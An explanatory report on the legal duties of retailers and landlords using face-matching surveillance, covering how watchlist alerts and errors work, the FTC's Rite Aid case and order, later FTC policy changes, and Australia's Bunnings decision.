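# Duties of retailers and landlords that use AI surveillance on the public

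## How face matching in shops and housing works, and how it harms people

Face matching, better known as facial recognition, uses software to measure how alike two pictures of faces are. Shops use it at the door to spot people they suspect of theft or violence. Landlords use it to open the entrance for residents, and some local councils run it on cameras in housing blocks. The business that uses such a system is the deployer, and the company that supplies and sometimes runs it is the vendor.

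Retailers and landlords have reasons to want face matching. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's, in *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), cited an industry count of 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day across British retailers. But most people the cameras scan did not choose to be scanned, so the law in several countries requires deployers to justify the system, tell people about it, test it, keep its list of suspects accurate, check its output and correct mistakes. Some of these duties change what happens to a shopper at the door, while others mostly produce documents. Telling them apart requires knowing what the system does when someone walks in.

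### One visitor's path through a shop system

When a shopper enters a supermarket that uses face matching, a camera films her and software extracts a still image of her face. The fullest public account of what happens next is *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the privacy notice of Facewatch, a British vendor whose system Sainsbury's uses. Its details date from April 2025, and some may have changed since. The image goes to a server, where software converts it into a template, a set of numbers representing measurements of her face.

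The system then compares her template, like every visitor's, with the stored templates of people on the watchlist. Adding a person to the watchlist is called enrolment. To enrol someone with Facewatch, a shop reports an incident with a witness statement, and Facewatch reviews the report before accepting it. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes a preset threshold, the system sends staff a match alert, a message that the visitor appears to be on the watchlist. With a higher threshold, the system sends fewer wrong alerts but misses more people who are on the watchlist.

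The alert includes the visitor's image, stored pictures of the listed person, the type of offence, any warning marker such as violence, and a percentage. Facewatch misleadingly describes that percentage as the "certainty that the images are a match". A similarity score of 99% means that two face templates are close together on one algorithm's scale. The chance that they belong to the same person also depends on how many unlisted people pass the camera for each listed person who does.

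Most alerts can be wrong even when the false alert rate is low. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, illustrates a false alert rate of 0.1% as one wrong alert for every 1,000 people who pass. At that rate, a shop with 3,000 visitors a day, one of them on the watchlist, would get three wrong alerts a day. If the system recognises listed people nine times in ten, it would also get an average of 0.9 right alerts a day. Alert precision, the share of alerts that concern the person actually enrolled, would then be about 23% before any human check. Sainsbury's gives the accuracy of the Facewatch system as 99.98% but does not explain what the figure is a percentage of. Precision in this shop would be 60% if the figure means one wrong alert per 5,000 visitors, and 99.98% if it means one wrong alert per 5,000 alerts.

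Facewatch gives two descriptions of its human checks in its notice. In one, it sends an alert if a second algorithm finds at least 99% similarity or if one of its analysts accepts the match. In the other, a trained employee checks every alert. If the first is accurate, a high-scoring alert could reach the shop before anyone has looked at it. When an alert arrives, a member of shop staff compares the pictures with the visitor and either presses "no match" or follows the shop's policy, which may mean doing nothing, watching the person or telling them to leave.

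Our shopper's scores all fell below the threshold, so the system deletes her template at once and she notices nothing. But Facewatch keeps photographs of the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so that a shop that discovers a theft on Wednesday can enrol someone who came in on Monday. Sainsbury's tells customers that the system deletes the image instantly if it does not recognise them. Facewatch may have changed its practice, or Sainsbury's may have its own terms. Otherwise, Sainsbury's customers have a wrong idea of what happens to their pictures. For people on the watchlist, Facewatch keeps the data for up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon or an assault causing injury, or a threat of either.

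### Apartment doors, recorded video and behaviour

At an apartment door, the same kind of software can run a one-to-one check. The resident first identifies herself, for example with a key fob, and the system compares her face with the single template on file for that fob. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* that people take part directly in a one-to-one check and know why, while live scanning captures everyone in a space. If there is no fob, the system has to search the templates of all approved residents, which is technically closer to a watchlist search, although the list is of people to let in.

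Face matching in shops harms people when the software finds a match it should not have found, whereas in housing it harms residents when the software fails to recognise them and locks them out of their own building. The remedy is a second way in, and the ICO suggests a key code or another entrance.

Housing has watchlists too. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* reports that many such cameras were in housing blocks. North Tyneside council, in north-east England, confirmed to reporters that it ran watchlists and added people at the request of the local police.

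Retailers can also search recorded video by face after an incident, without scanning visitors as they arrive. Auror, a vendor of crime-reporting software, described a trial of this kind at Tesco, in which trained staff at a central security hub reviewed footage of thefts and serious incidents and could run a still image through face matching as part of an investigation. *Daily Mail* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's story by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported on 30 November 2026 that Tesco would adopt the method across 3,000 stores. The group's director objected to "daily digital ID checks" at the supermarket, a phrase that fits live scanning better than Tesco's trial, in which staff searched for a face only after an incident. But a mistaken search result can still link an innocent person to a crime.

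A third tool, behaviour detection, detects movements such as a hand going from a shelf to a coat pocket. It does not need to identify anyone, but it can still send a guard to the wrong customer.

### Three kinds of mistake

When a shop accuses an innocent person after a match alert, the cause is usually one of three problems. All three feel much the same to the person, but each needs a different fix.

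A matching error, or false positive, is an alert on a person who is not the one enrolled. For example, a camera may catch a shopper's face half in shadow, and her template may score above the threshold against that of a woman who stole perfume from another branch. The shop cannot fix this by deleting the shopper from the watchlist, because she is not on it, and she may set off the same alert on every visit as long as the other woman's picture stays on the list. The technical fixes are a higher threshold, a better camera position and a clearer picture of the enrolled woman. Staff will also catch some errors if they compare the two faces properly before speaking to the shopper.

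A listing error occurs when the software correctly recognises someone who should never have been on the watchlist. For example, a manager might misread the time on a recording and enrol a man who paid for his razor blades instead of the thief, who was the customer before him. A better camera would make things worse for him because the system would recognise him more reliably. To correct the error, someone has to review the evidence, delete the entry and check that it has been removed everywhere it was shared. That check matters with Facewatch because its customers can receive alerts about people whom another organisation enrolled, as the ICO noted in a letter closing an investigation of the company.

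Some cases are hard to classify. Consumer NZ, New Zealand's consumer association, published the story of a shopper who left a supermarket without paying because his children distracted him at the checkout and he did not notice his card had been declined. Security staff correctly identified him on a later visit. He had not meant to steal, so whether he belonged on a watchlist depends on what the shop says the list is for.

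The third kind, the approach error, occurs when the alert concerns one person and staff confront another. For example, a listed man in a grey anorak enters a shop, and a minute later a guard stops a different man in a grey anorak. The software and the list were both correct, so staff have to change how they confirm that they are facing the person in the picture. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Sainsbury's gave this kind of error as the explanation after staff ejected a customer in south London, and the man still had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to establish that he was not on a list.

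An accuracy figure for the software, however high, can therefore only count matching errors. Vendors and shops tend to describe the other two kinds as human error, which is fair, but it leaves them out of the figure the public sees. A human check doesn't reliably catch matching errors. Big Brother Watch's *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) recounts that Facewatch admitted a mistake over a teenager in a Home Bargains shop. Both the software and the company's "super-recogniser", an employee with an unusual talent for faces, had taken her for someone else.

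### What it does to people

The teenager suffered several of the usual harms. Staff accused her of theft, searched her bag and put her out of the shop, and the alert system barred her from other shops that used it. Such confrontations mostly happen in front of other customers, often neighbours, and people who contacted Big Brother Watch described humiliation and anxiety about going into other shops. Many could not find out what they were accused of without first sending the vendor more personal data, such as identity documents.

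Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, and its cases come from people who contacted it. In February 2026 it said there were dozens of them. In November its director said hundreds of people were on watchlists by mistake, but gave no breakdown. Neither number is an error rate. Some people affected by a mistake never learn that a camera was involved, so complaints probably undercount the mistakes, but nobody can tell by how much from these figures.

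A ban can embarrass someone and, where the shop is also the local pharmacy, cut them off from medicine. This was a real possibility at the US chain Rite Aid, which the Federal Trade Commission barred from using face recognition for five years. At an apartment door, a tenant can lose access to their home. Facewatch planned in 2026 to alert police directly when the most serious offenders trigger a match, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*, and its chief executive said alerts are delivered in four seconds. A matching error could then bring officers to an innocent shopper. *Privacy implications of facial recognition technology (FRT) in retail security*, by the lawyers Leino and Katamba (2025), also warns of systematic discrimination if a system misidentifies some groups more often than others.

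A live system has to make a template of every visitor's face to find the few people it is looking for, and most visitors have done nothing wrong. Some do not mind, but in a survey reported by The Grocer, 59% of shoppers were uncomfortable with shops using face recognition and other AI to track them. The harm of being scanned is slight for any one person, but better matching would not remove it because it does not depend on a mistake.

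### The scale in 2026

Facewatch's system was in nearly 400 British shops in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. By July 2026, more than 125 retailers were using it in thousands of stores. Sainsbury's began with two shops in September 2025, had the system in 55 by July 2026, and planned to reach about 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Two hundred shops would be roughly one in seven of its total.

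Facewatch's alerts have also increased, from an average of 693 a day in 2024 to 1,415 a day in 2025. It sent 297,433 in the first half of 2026, according to Asian Trader's *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits*. That is about 1,640 a day, with a record 57,111 in June. The company presents each alert as a visit by a known offender, which assumes that every match and every watchlist entry was correct. Across thousands of stores, the total is less than one alert per store per day, so a busy supermarket scans thousands of faces for each alert.

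### Who runs these systems, and who answers for them

Few of the people who operate face matching know much about it. Guards do not choose the threshold for a match, and in many cases neither do retailers. Facewatch runs Amazon's face recognition software as a second check alongside its own. In its marketing, it tells customers that they need not worry about the responsibility for decisions on sharing data. Big Brother Watch argues that staff believe the software over the person in front of them, partly because of such marketing. Local Government Lawyer reported that an earlier UK Information Commissioner feared organisations would use live face matching "inappropriately, excessively or even recklessly".

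Legal duties fall mostly on the companies rather than the guard. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private businesses to give written notice and get a written release before scanning someone's face geometry, and lets people sue businesses that don't. UK and EU data protection law prohibits using biometric data to identify a person unless the organisation has both a general lawful basis and one of a short list of special justifications. Australia's Privacy Act treats such data as sensitive information, which businesses may generally collect only with consent or under a specific exception.

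UK and EU law places most of its duties on the data controller, whoever decides why and how an organisation uses personal data. One duty is to write an impact assessment before use, which analyses the risks to people and how the organisation will reduce them. Facewatch says it is the controller of all the data it processes and is distinct from its customers, with whom it has a data-sharing agreement. But the shop still decides whether to install the camera, whom to report and what its staff do after an alert, and it is hard to see who else could be responsible for those decisions. Other vendors divide the work differently. The live system that Auror launched in Britain in July 2026 leaves each retailer in control of its own watchlist (Tarre, 2026, *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores*). The man with the razor blades would need the shop to delete his entry under Auror's arrangement,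 and the vendor to delete it under Facewatch's.

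## The Rite Aid case: what went wrong and what the order required

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face matching on its customers from at least 2012 until 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company over it in December 2023 and announced a settlement the same day. The case documents are among the most detailed public accounts of what shop staff did with face-matching alerts and what a regulator thinks the shop should have done instead.

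The FTC (2023) made its allegations in a complaint to a federal court in Pennsylvania, and no court decided whether they were true. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them in the settlement, but said in a press statement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The account below is therefore the FTC's, but much of it comes from Rite Aid's own alert logs, internal documents and customer complaints, which makes it more solid than most untested allegations.

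"Pilot" is an odd word for eight years of use, and the FTC applied it to an early trial in a few stores before a wider rollout. Rite Aid has a better case that the program was small. The FTC's press release referred to hundreds of stores, while The BL:UF's newsletter article *The FTC Banned Rite Aid From Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* put the number at about 200. The lower figure fits the complaint, in which a little over 130 stores made up a majority of those with the system.

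### How Rite Aid built and used its watchlist

Rite Aid wanted to "drive and keep persons of interest out of" its stores. Most persons of interest were people the company believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its shops, or people the police had asked businesses to look out for. Staff took pictures of these people from security footage, from the face-matching cameras or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. The company trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

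Rite Aid used cameras to try to capture an image of everyone who came in. When a match's score met a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' work phones. Each alert showed the two pictures and an instruction but generally left out the score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

Most enrolments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant walking up to the person, asking them to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the person and offer customer service, escort a patient to the pharmacy counter, or call 911. Rite Aid did not tell customers about any of this and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the press.

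### The wrong alerts

Rite Aid did not know how often its system was wrong. The system from its original vendor could not record the outcome of an alert. The replacement, from another vendor, let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or note that they had asked the person to leave, and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff skipped this for about two thirds of alerts but still logged thousands of bad matches. Nobody can calculate the alert precision from this log, because the alerts that staff recorded may not resemble the rest.

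The FTC also counted alerts that were unlikely to be correct, regardless of what staff had recorded about them. More than 5,000 came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Distance alone is weak evidence of a false match, since thieves can travel. But more than 2,000 alerts came too soon after a distant alert for the same enrolment for one person to have plausibly caused both. For example, a picture from a Los Angeles store set off more than 30 alerts in New York City and Philadelphia between February and July 2020, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. One person could have flown that route in a day, but is unlikely to have done so that often.

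A few pictures caused much of the harm. One picture on the watchlist produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from Seattle to Norfolk, Virginia. Staff in several of those stores acted on the alerts, and some customers had to leave. On 16 May 2020, employees in the Bronx enrolled another picture, which set off over 1,000 alerts by July. That was nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000. Over 99% of the alerts for the Bronx picture came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of them, all bad matches, and Rite Aid left the picture on the watchlist.

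A blurred or badly lit picture can resemble many people. Rite Aid's original vendor had warned it that an enrolment without a good photograph "is not useful", and the company wrote a quality standard that asked for even lighting, both ears equally visible, no glasses and a neutral expression. This is roughly the standard for a passport photograph, and a picture of someone stealing is unlikely to meet it. An employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face-matching cameras were inadequate, partly because the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight and many of the crimes happened after dark. Rite Aid enrolled such pictures anyway. An executive complained to a vendor that one had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day somebody uploaded it. The instruction for a match with that picture was to contact the police.

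These figures are all for matching errors. The complaint gives no figure for listing errors, but a company that pushes for as many enrolments as possible and never deletes them has probably made some.

### Vendors, training and the people staff stopped

Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results before using its system. Its contract with the original vendor should have prompted it to ask. In that contract, the vendor made no "representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its face recognition and disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Some of that vendor's alerts carried a similar disclaimer and put the cost of correcting any mistake on the user. The replacement vendor was only a little more forthcoming, with alerts that read "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion.

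Shop employees had to exercise this discretion. Rite Aid's policy was to give those who operated the system one to two hours of training, but it almost never checked or recorded that they had received it. Much of the training material covered how to use the website and app and add people to the watchlist. It barely mentioned false alerts, if at all, and Rite Aid did not teach employees how to compare two faces. Some employees used the system without authorisation or any training.

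To confirm a customer's identity before asking them to leave, Rite Aid staff were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist entry. But by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of occasions when they asked someone to leave because of an unnamed entry, which means they were relying on their own comparison of two photographs.

Staff also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was to observe the customer or provide service, they more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them. Rite Aid would have noticed this if it had read its own log.

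Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a wrong alert, and her mother told the company that she had missed work because the girl was so distraught. In another store, the system matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they noticed the mismatch. The FTC also alleged that staff followed customers, accused them in front of their children or colleagues and turned them away without their medicines. One customer wrote to Rite Aid that its staff "should be absolutely sure" before approaching anyone this way.

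### Who the cameras watched

About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people are the largest single group, but about 60% of the stores with face matching were in plurality non-White areas. A store in a plurality non-White area was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as one in a plurality-White area. Rite Aid had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores on public transport routes, and it may have had theft figures to justify that. The FTC charged that the company never considered whom the choice would affect, but the complaint does not allege that it chose the stores because of race.

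The evidence that the software itself made more mistakes with some groups is less direct. The press release described the system as more likely to generate false positives in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities. The FTC's complaint alleged that alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Alerts for people with typically feminine first names also had lower scores. Both patterns fit earlier research. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), a statement by a US privacy group, cited a 2019 government study of industry software in which false positives were most common for Black women. But low scores could also have come from worse cameras or darker entrances in those stores. Testing could have settled the question, but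 Rite Aid never did any. EPIC also noted that the FTC did not name the vendors, so outsiders cannot look up the products in published tests.

### Why the FTC called this unfair

The United States has no general federal law on face matching in shops, so the FTC relied on the ban on unfair practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress added this test in 1994 because the agency had interpreted "unfair" too broadly, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

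If the allegations are true, Rite Aid's customers clearly suffered injuries. A search, a public accusation or a refused prescription is more than an annoyance. The FTC did not have to prove harm to every person the system wrongly flagged, because a likely injury is enough.

Shoppers also could not have avoided the harm, because they did not know about the cameras, which Rite Aid had hidden. A sign would have helped only somewhat. A shopper who read it still could not know that her face resembled a blurred photograph from Virginia, and her only precaution would be to use another pharmacy.

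If the case had been contested, the FTC would have had the most difficulty with the question of benefits. Its complaint asserted that the harms outweighed them but gave no estimate of how much theft or violence the system had prevented. A retailer with good figures on assaults against its staff could have challenged this. But the FTC made its task easier by defining the unfair practice as using face matching "without taking reasonable steps to address the risks" of wrong alerts. On that definition, the benefit to be weighed is arguably just the money and effort Rite Aid saved by not testing, training or keeping records, and it is difficult to see how that helped customers.

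The framing also limits what other shops can learn from the case. The FTC did not claim that scanning customers is unlawful or that being scanned is itself an injury, and it did not make secrecy a separate charge. A retailer that tested its system, trained its staff and acted on what it found would have a good defence to the same complaint.

Seven months before it sued, the FTC set out how it would apply the test to data about people's bodies in *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, by Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya. Practices it might treat as unfair included ignoring foreseeable risks, collecting such data covertly, failing to vet third parties, and failing to train staff or monitor results, according to *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* (2023), a lawyers' summary. The statement also warned that false positives could lead to false accusations,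 as *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority* noted. The Rite Aid complaint gave evidence of much of what was on that list. Rite Aid had stopped using face matching nearly three years before the statement came out, so the statement could not have guided it. The FTC did not need the statement to bring the case, because the charge rested on the Act.

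### The order as a checklist

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops and on its website for five years. It also sets conditions for any automated security system that uses biometric data, such as faces, voices or gait. Those conditions would have applied to other biometric systems immediately and to face matching after the ban ended. The order exempts ordinary security cameras, staff log-ins and medical uses to which people have expressly consented. In the order, "gallery" means a watchlist and "output" means an alert.

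The table puts each alleged failure beside the duty that answers it.

| What the FTC alleged | What the order required | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid used face matching for years without controlling its risks | Use no face recognition in stores or online | For five years |
| It built up a store of customers' images through an unfair practice | Delete the images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside recipients to do the same | Within 45 days; notify recipients within 60 |
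| It considered no risk to customers | Assess in writing how the system could harm people, and whether some groups face more risk | Before use, then yearly |
| It tested neither vendor's system | Test in realistic conditions with people who have consented, and measure wrong alerts overall and by group | Before use, then yearly |
| It accepted vendors that disclaimed accuracy | Choose capable vendors and bind them by contract to supply what the assessment needs | When choosing and keeping a vendor |
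| It gave staff brief training and did not check that they had it | Train every operator to judge matches and picture quality, and to know the system's limits and their own biases | At least yearly |
| Staff left about two thirds of alerts unresolved | Record whether each alert was wrong and what staff did about it | Every alert |
| Staff acted more harshly than instructed | Review what staff did, correct the training and take unsafe operators off the system | At least yearly |
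| It pushed for as many enrolments as possible | Have a reasonable basis for each one | Every enrolment |
| It kept pictures that caused repeated wrong alerts | Review the watchlist and remove any picture tied to two wrong alerts, or of poor quality | At least monthly |
| It kept enrolment pictures indefinitely | Set a written deletion date, normally no more than five years away | Before use |
| It hid the system | Post clear notices, and write to people it enrols or acts against | Notices in 30 days; letters around the time of the event |
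| It carried on despite customers' complaints | Investigate each complaint, confirm receipt and send a written answer | Receipt in 7 days; answer within 30 days after that |
| It carried on despite knowing of wrong alerts | Stop if there is no sound evidence of accuracy, or if serious risks remain | At any time |

The yearly assessment resembles the impact assessment in UK and EU law, but the order is more specific about what it must cover. Rite Aid would have had to consider what its staff were likely to do after a wrong alert, which data the developers had used to train the software, and what kind of neighbourhood each camera was in. It would also have had to consider whether people could avoid the system without losing access to the shop, which is close to the second part of the unfairness test. The board of directors would have received the result every year. By contrast, when Rite Aid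 employees argued in an internal presentation for expanding the programme after the trial, they named one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

The testing duty would have required Rite Aid to reproduce its real conditions, including its own cameras and the employees who judge the alerts, rather than rely on a vendor's certificate. Rite Aid would also have had to check the results against something other than the software, such as identity documents, and measure any statistically significant difference between groups in the rate of wrong alerts.

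The monthly review is the duty that most directly addresses the problem with the Bronx picture. Staff had logged outcomes for only a small fraction of its 1,000 alerts, but two bad matches would have been enough to require its removal, so it should have come off the list by the middle of June 2020 at the latest. The rule works less well for the picture that set off over 900 alerts in five days, because all of those alerts could have come between two reviews. A sensible deployer would have the software suspend any picture as soon as it produced a second wrong alert, which the order permits but does not require. The rule also depends on the logging duty, because a picture will have no wrong matches on record if staff never mark an alert as wrong and no customer complains.

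Rite Aid would have had difficulty writing to people on its watchlist, since it did not know most of their names. The order excuses a missing letter only where safety or the nature of the incident makes notice impossible. That exception might well cover thieves who fled unidentified, and if so it would cover a large part of a typical shop's list. Letters to people whom staff act against are more practical, because the person is present. Each would have to give the time and place of the alert, describe what staff did and how it related to the alert, and explain how to complain.

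The complaints procedure suits matching errors better than listing errors. Rite Aid would have had to find out whether the alert was inaccurate and whether staff had responded properly, which covers matching errors and many of the mistakes staff make when they act on an alert. But someone listed by mistake could complain and be told, truthfully, that the alert was accurate. He would have to rely on the monthly review, which also removes people whom the shop enrolled without a reasonable basis, or on a generous reading of "inaccurate", which the order defines to include "misleading" alerts.

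The order let Rite Aid keep a shoplifter's picture for up to five years, much longer than Facewatch's usual 12 months, but no longer than its stated purpose required. Rite Aid also had to explain how it had chosen the period and consider whether older pictures cause more wrong alerts. The deletion duty for the old system was stricter and covered the vendors and any models they had derived from customers' pictures. Government bodies were the only outside recipients exempted, so Rite Aid did not have to ask the police to delete anything it had given them.

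Under the order, Rite Aid could not run a system unless it held competent scientific evidence that the alerts were likely to be accurate. A retailer whose vendor disclaimed accuracy, and which had run no tests of its own, could not have switched the system on under this rule. Rite Aid also had to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that wrong alerts created a risk of substantial injury or severe distress and the company could not promptly remove most of that risk. Read literally, this second condition is demanding, because every live system sends some wrong alerts, and a shop that ejects people because of them would struggle to show that it had removed most of the risk. The most likely way to comply would be to change what staff do after an alert.

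A large part of the order concerns data security. In 2010 the FTC had already ordered Rite Aid to protect customers' personal information, and the second charge in the 2023 complaint was that it had broken that order. Since 2017 Rite Aid had passed personal information to more than 420 service providers, and it had vetted a number of them by phone without keeping a record. The new order replaced the old one and required a security programme, an independent assessment every two years and an annual certificate from the chief executive, whether or not Rite Aid had any face-matching cameras. It included no fine and no payment to the people staff had accused.

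### What happened to Rite Aid

The alert records in the complaint end in July 2020, and Rite Aid stopped using face matching that year. The FTC says it did so only after learning that press coverage was about to appear. Rite Aid says it stopped before the FTC's investigation began. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the press influenced the decision more than the regulator did. Media attention was also the only risk the company had identified.

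Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. The FTC filed its complaint on 19 December, after a 3–0 vote. According to the FTC's *Decision*, Judge Kelley Hodge approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its order on 5 March. By then the cameras had been off for more than three years, so the ban only prevented the company from bringing them back until 2029. Rite Aid had liquidated completely less than two years after the ban, according to The BL:UF.

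The order appears to be still in force. In January 2026 the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, described the ban and the other duties in the present tense. The order lasts until at least March 2044 and also binds Rite Aid's successors and assigns, though it is unclear whether any now exist. Rite Aid stopped operating before the ban expired, so there is no example of a retailer running face matching under the conditions in the table.

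### What the FTC has done since

All three commissioners who voted for the Rite Aid case have left. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reported that President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, and that the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026. The FTC now has two members, both Republicans. In its 2023 statement, EPIC hoped that Rite Aid was "just the beginning of a trend". The agency has since pursued vendors over claims about their products, but it has generally moved away from the thinking behind the Rite Aid order.

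In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. It also said that Section 5 gives it no power to bring discrimination claims at all. At the same time, it agreed to relax three earlier settlements involving car dealers. Rite Aid's was not among them, and the main charge against the company would survive the new policy because it concerned wrong alerts that could injure anyone. The policy would weaken the parts of the case about race and sex. If a shop's system misidentified Black customers twice as often as White ones, the FTC could still act on the misidentifications, but it could no longer treat the difference as the violation. A new order might also omit the requirement to test for such differences. American Banker noted that some states, including California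 and Illinois, have written disparate-impact liability into their own laws.

In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported. The FTC also found that its original complaint had not met the Act's legal requirements, according to Proskauer's *FTC focus calibrating Biden era issues in 2026s 1st half*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented when the agency issued the order, objecting to punishing a company for what someone might do with its tool. That objection does not apply to Rite Aid, which used its AI tool itself and whose staff had already searched and ejected people.

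The 2023 statement on biometric information was still on the FTC's website in January 2026, with its three signatories listed as former commissioners, but the agency may withdraw it. The FTC withdrew another Biden-era policy, on health apps, in a half-page notice, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*. The Washington Legal Foundation also noted that the agency's plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention "commercial surveillance", the subject of a broad privacy rule that the FTC had begun to draft and seems to have dropped. Withdrawing the statement would not make Rite Aid's conduct lawful, since the test for unfairness is in the FTC Act, but retailers would lose the clearest general notice of how the agency applies that test to cameras.

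The FTC's remaining interest in how shops watch their customers now centers on prices. In August 2026 it proposed to warn companies that using personal data to set prices without disclosing it could break the law (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*). In October it warned retailers about AI-powered pricing (Broderick, 2026, *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*). A shop can provide the disclosure described in the August proposal with a notice, whereas Rite Aid would have had to do much more to resume its AI surveillance.

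## Deciding whether face matching may be used at all

The FTC accused Rite Aid of scanning its customers carelessly but never argued that it should not have scanned them. Privacy regulators in Australia, Canada and the EU first ask whether a shop had good enough reasons to scan everyone who walked in. The question hardly arises in Illinois, where a shop can scan anyone who has signed a release.

Australia has probably examined this question in the most detail. In February 2026, a tribunal there ruled that Bunnings, a chain of very large hardware stores, had been entitled to scan customers' faces without their consent. The ruling reversed the main finding of the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC then rewrote its guidance for shops.

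### What a shop has to be able to answer

Australia's Privacy Act normally requires consent for face matching. A shop open to the public cannot get consent from everyone who comes in, and the OAIC does not generally accept a sign at the entrance as consent. The shop therefore needs one of the Act's exceptions, such as a law that specifically calls for face matching. South Australia, for example, requires it in venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines, to keep out people barred from gambling.

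Most shops have no such law to rely on. They must show either a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety, or suspected crime or serious misconduct connected with their business. In both cases they must also reasonably believe that they need to collect the data.

The OAIC's July guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), sets out what a deployer should assess and record before turning on a system. The shop has to describe the problem precisely, and the OAIC treats a safety problem and refund fraud as different purposes that may need separate assessments. The shop then needs evidence, such as records of how often people threaten staff, whether they carry weapons and whether the same people come back. The evidence has to fit the stores where the system will be used. A chain can cover similar stores with one assessment if it records how it chose them, but a small shop with one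 door in a shopping centre cannot rely on the justification for a warehouse that customers drive into.

The shop also has to consider less intrusive measures, such as better ordinary cameras, plain-clothes guards, staff training and court orders against known offenders. It does not have to prove that each would fail, but it must be able to explain why they are not practical or effective. Court orders look promising, though there is very little evidence about them. According to an OAIC briefing, the supermarket chain Woolworths obtained 14 orders in the Australian Capital Territory and said that they had cut reoffending by 99%. This is the retailer's own figure, and some of those people may have gone to steal elsewhere. Even so, a shop that could get such orders would have to explain why it prefers to scan everyone.

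Finally, the shop weighs the benefit against the intrusion on every visitor. Convenience and low cost are not reasons to use face matching. The OAIC says scanning everyone would be disproportionate for less serious misconduct that involves no violence or repeated offending. It might also be disproportionate if the system dealt with only part of the problem.

The OAIC wants all this covered in an impact assessment, the first item in its *Privacy essentials checklist for considering facial recognition in physical settings*. Government agencies must write one for any project with a high privacy risk. Private businesses have no such explicit duty, as the law firm Holding Redlich noted in *Face Off* (2024), but the Commissioner treats an assessment as one of the "reasonable steps" the Act requires them to take.

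### What Bunnings did, and why the Commissioner objected

Bunnings tried face matching in one store in November 2018 and then used it in 62 stores that it considered high-risk, according to Pointon Partners' *To Scan or Not to Scan* (2026). This is why some accounts give 62 stores and others 63. All the stores were in Victoria and New South Wales, and the system ran until November 2021.

According to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, Bunnings' watchlist held a few hundred people, with pictures from its own cameras and from state police. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, another law firm's summary, lists the grounds for enrolment as violence or threats, organised retail crime, serious theft and refund fraud. Bunnings could enrol people it knew, or reasonably suspected, had done these things. A match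 alerted a small group of employees, who could call the police or remove the person from the store. If a visitor matched nobody, the store's server deleted the face data from its working memory in about four milliseconds.

Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, decided in October 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law, and published her decision in November. She accepted that the stores had a crime problem. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind explained that a system for spotting repeat offenders addressed only a small portion of the threats the company faced, and that a mask or balaclava could defeat it. Bunnings also had other measures, including guards, staff training and notices banning people from its stores.

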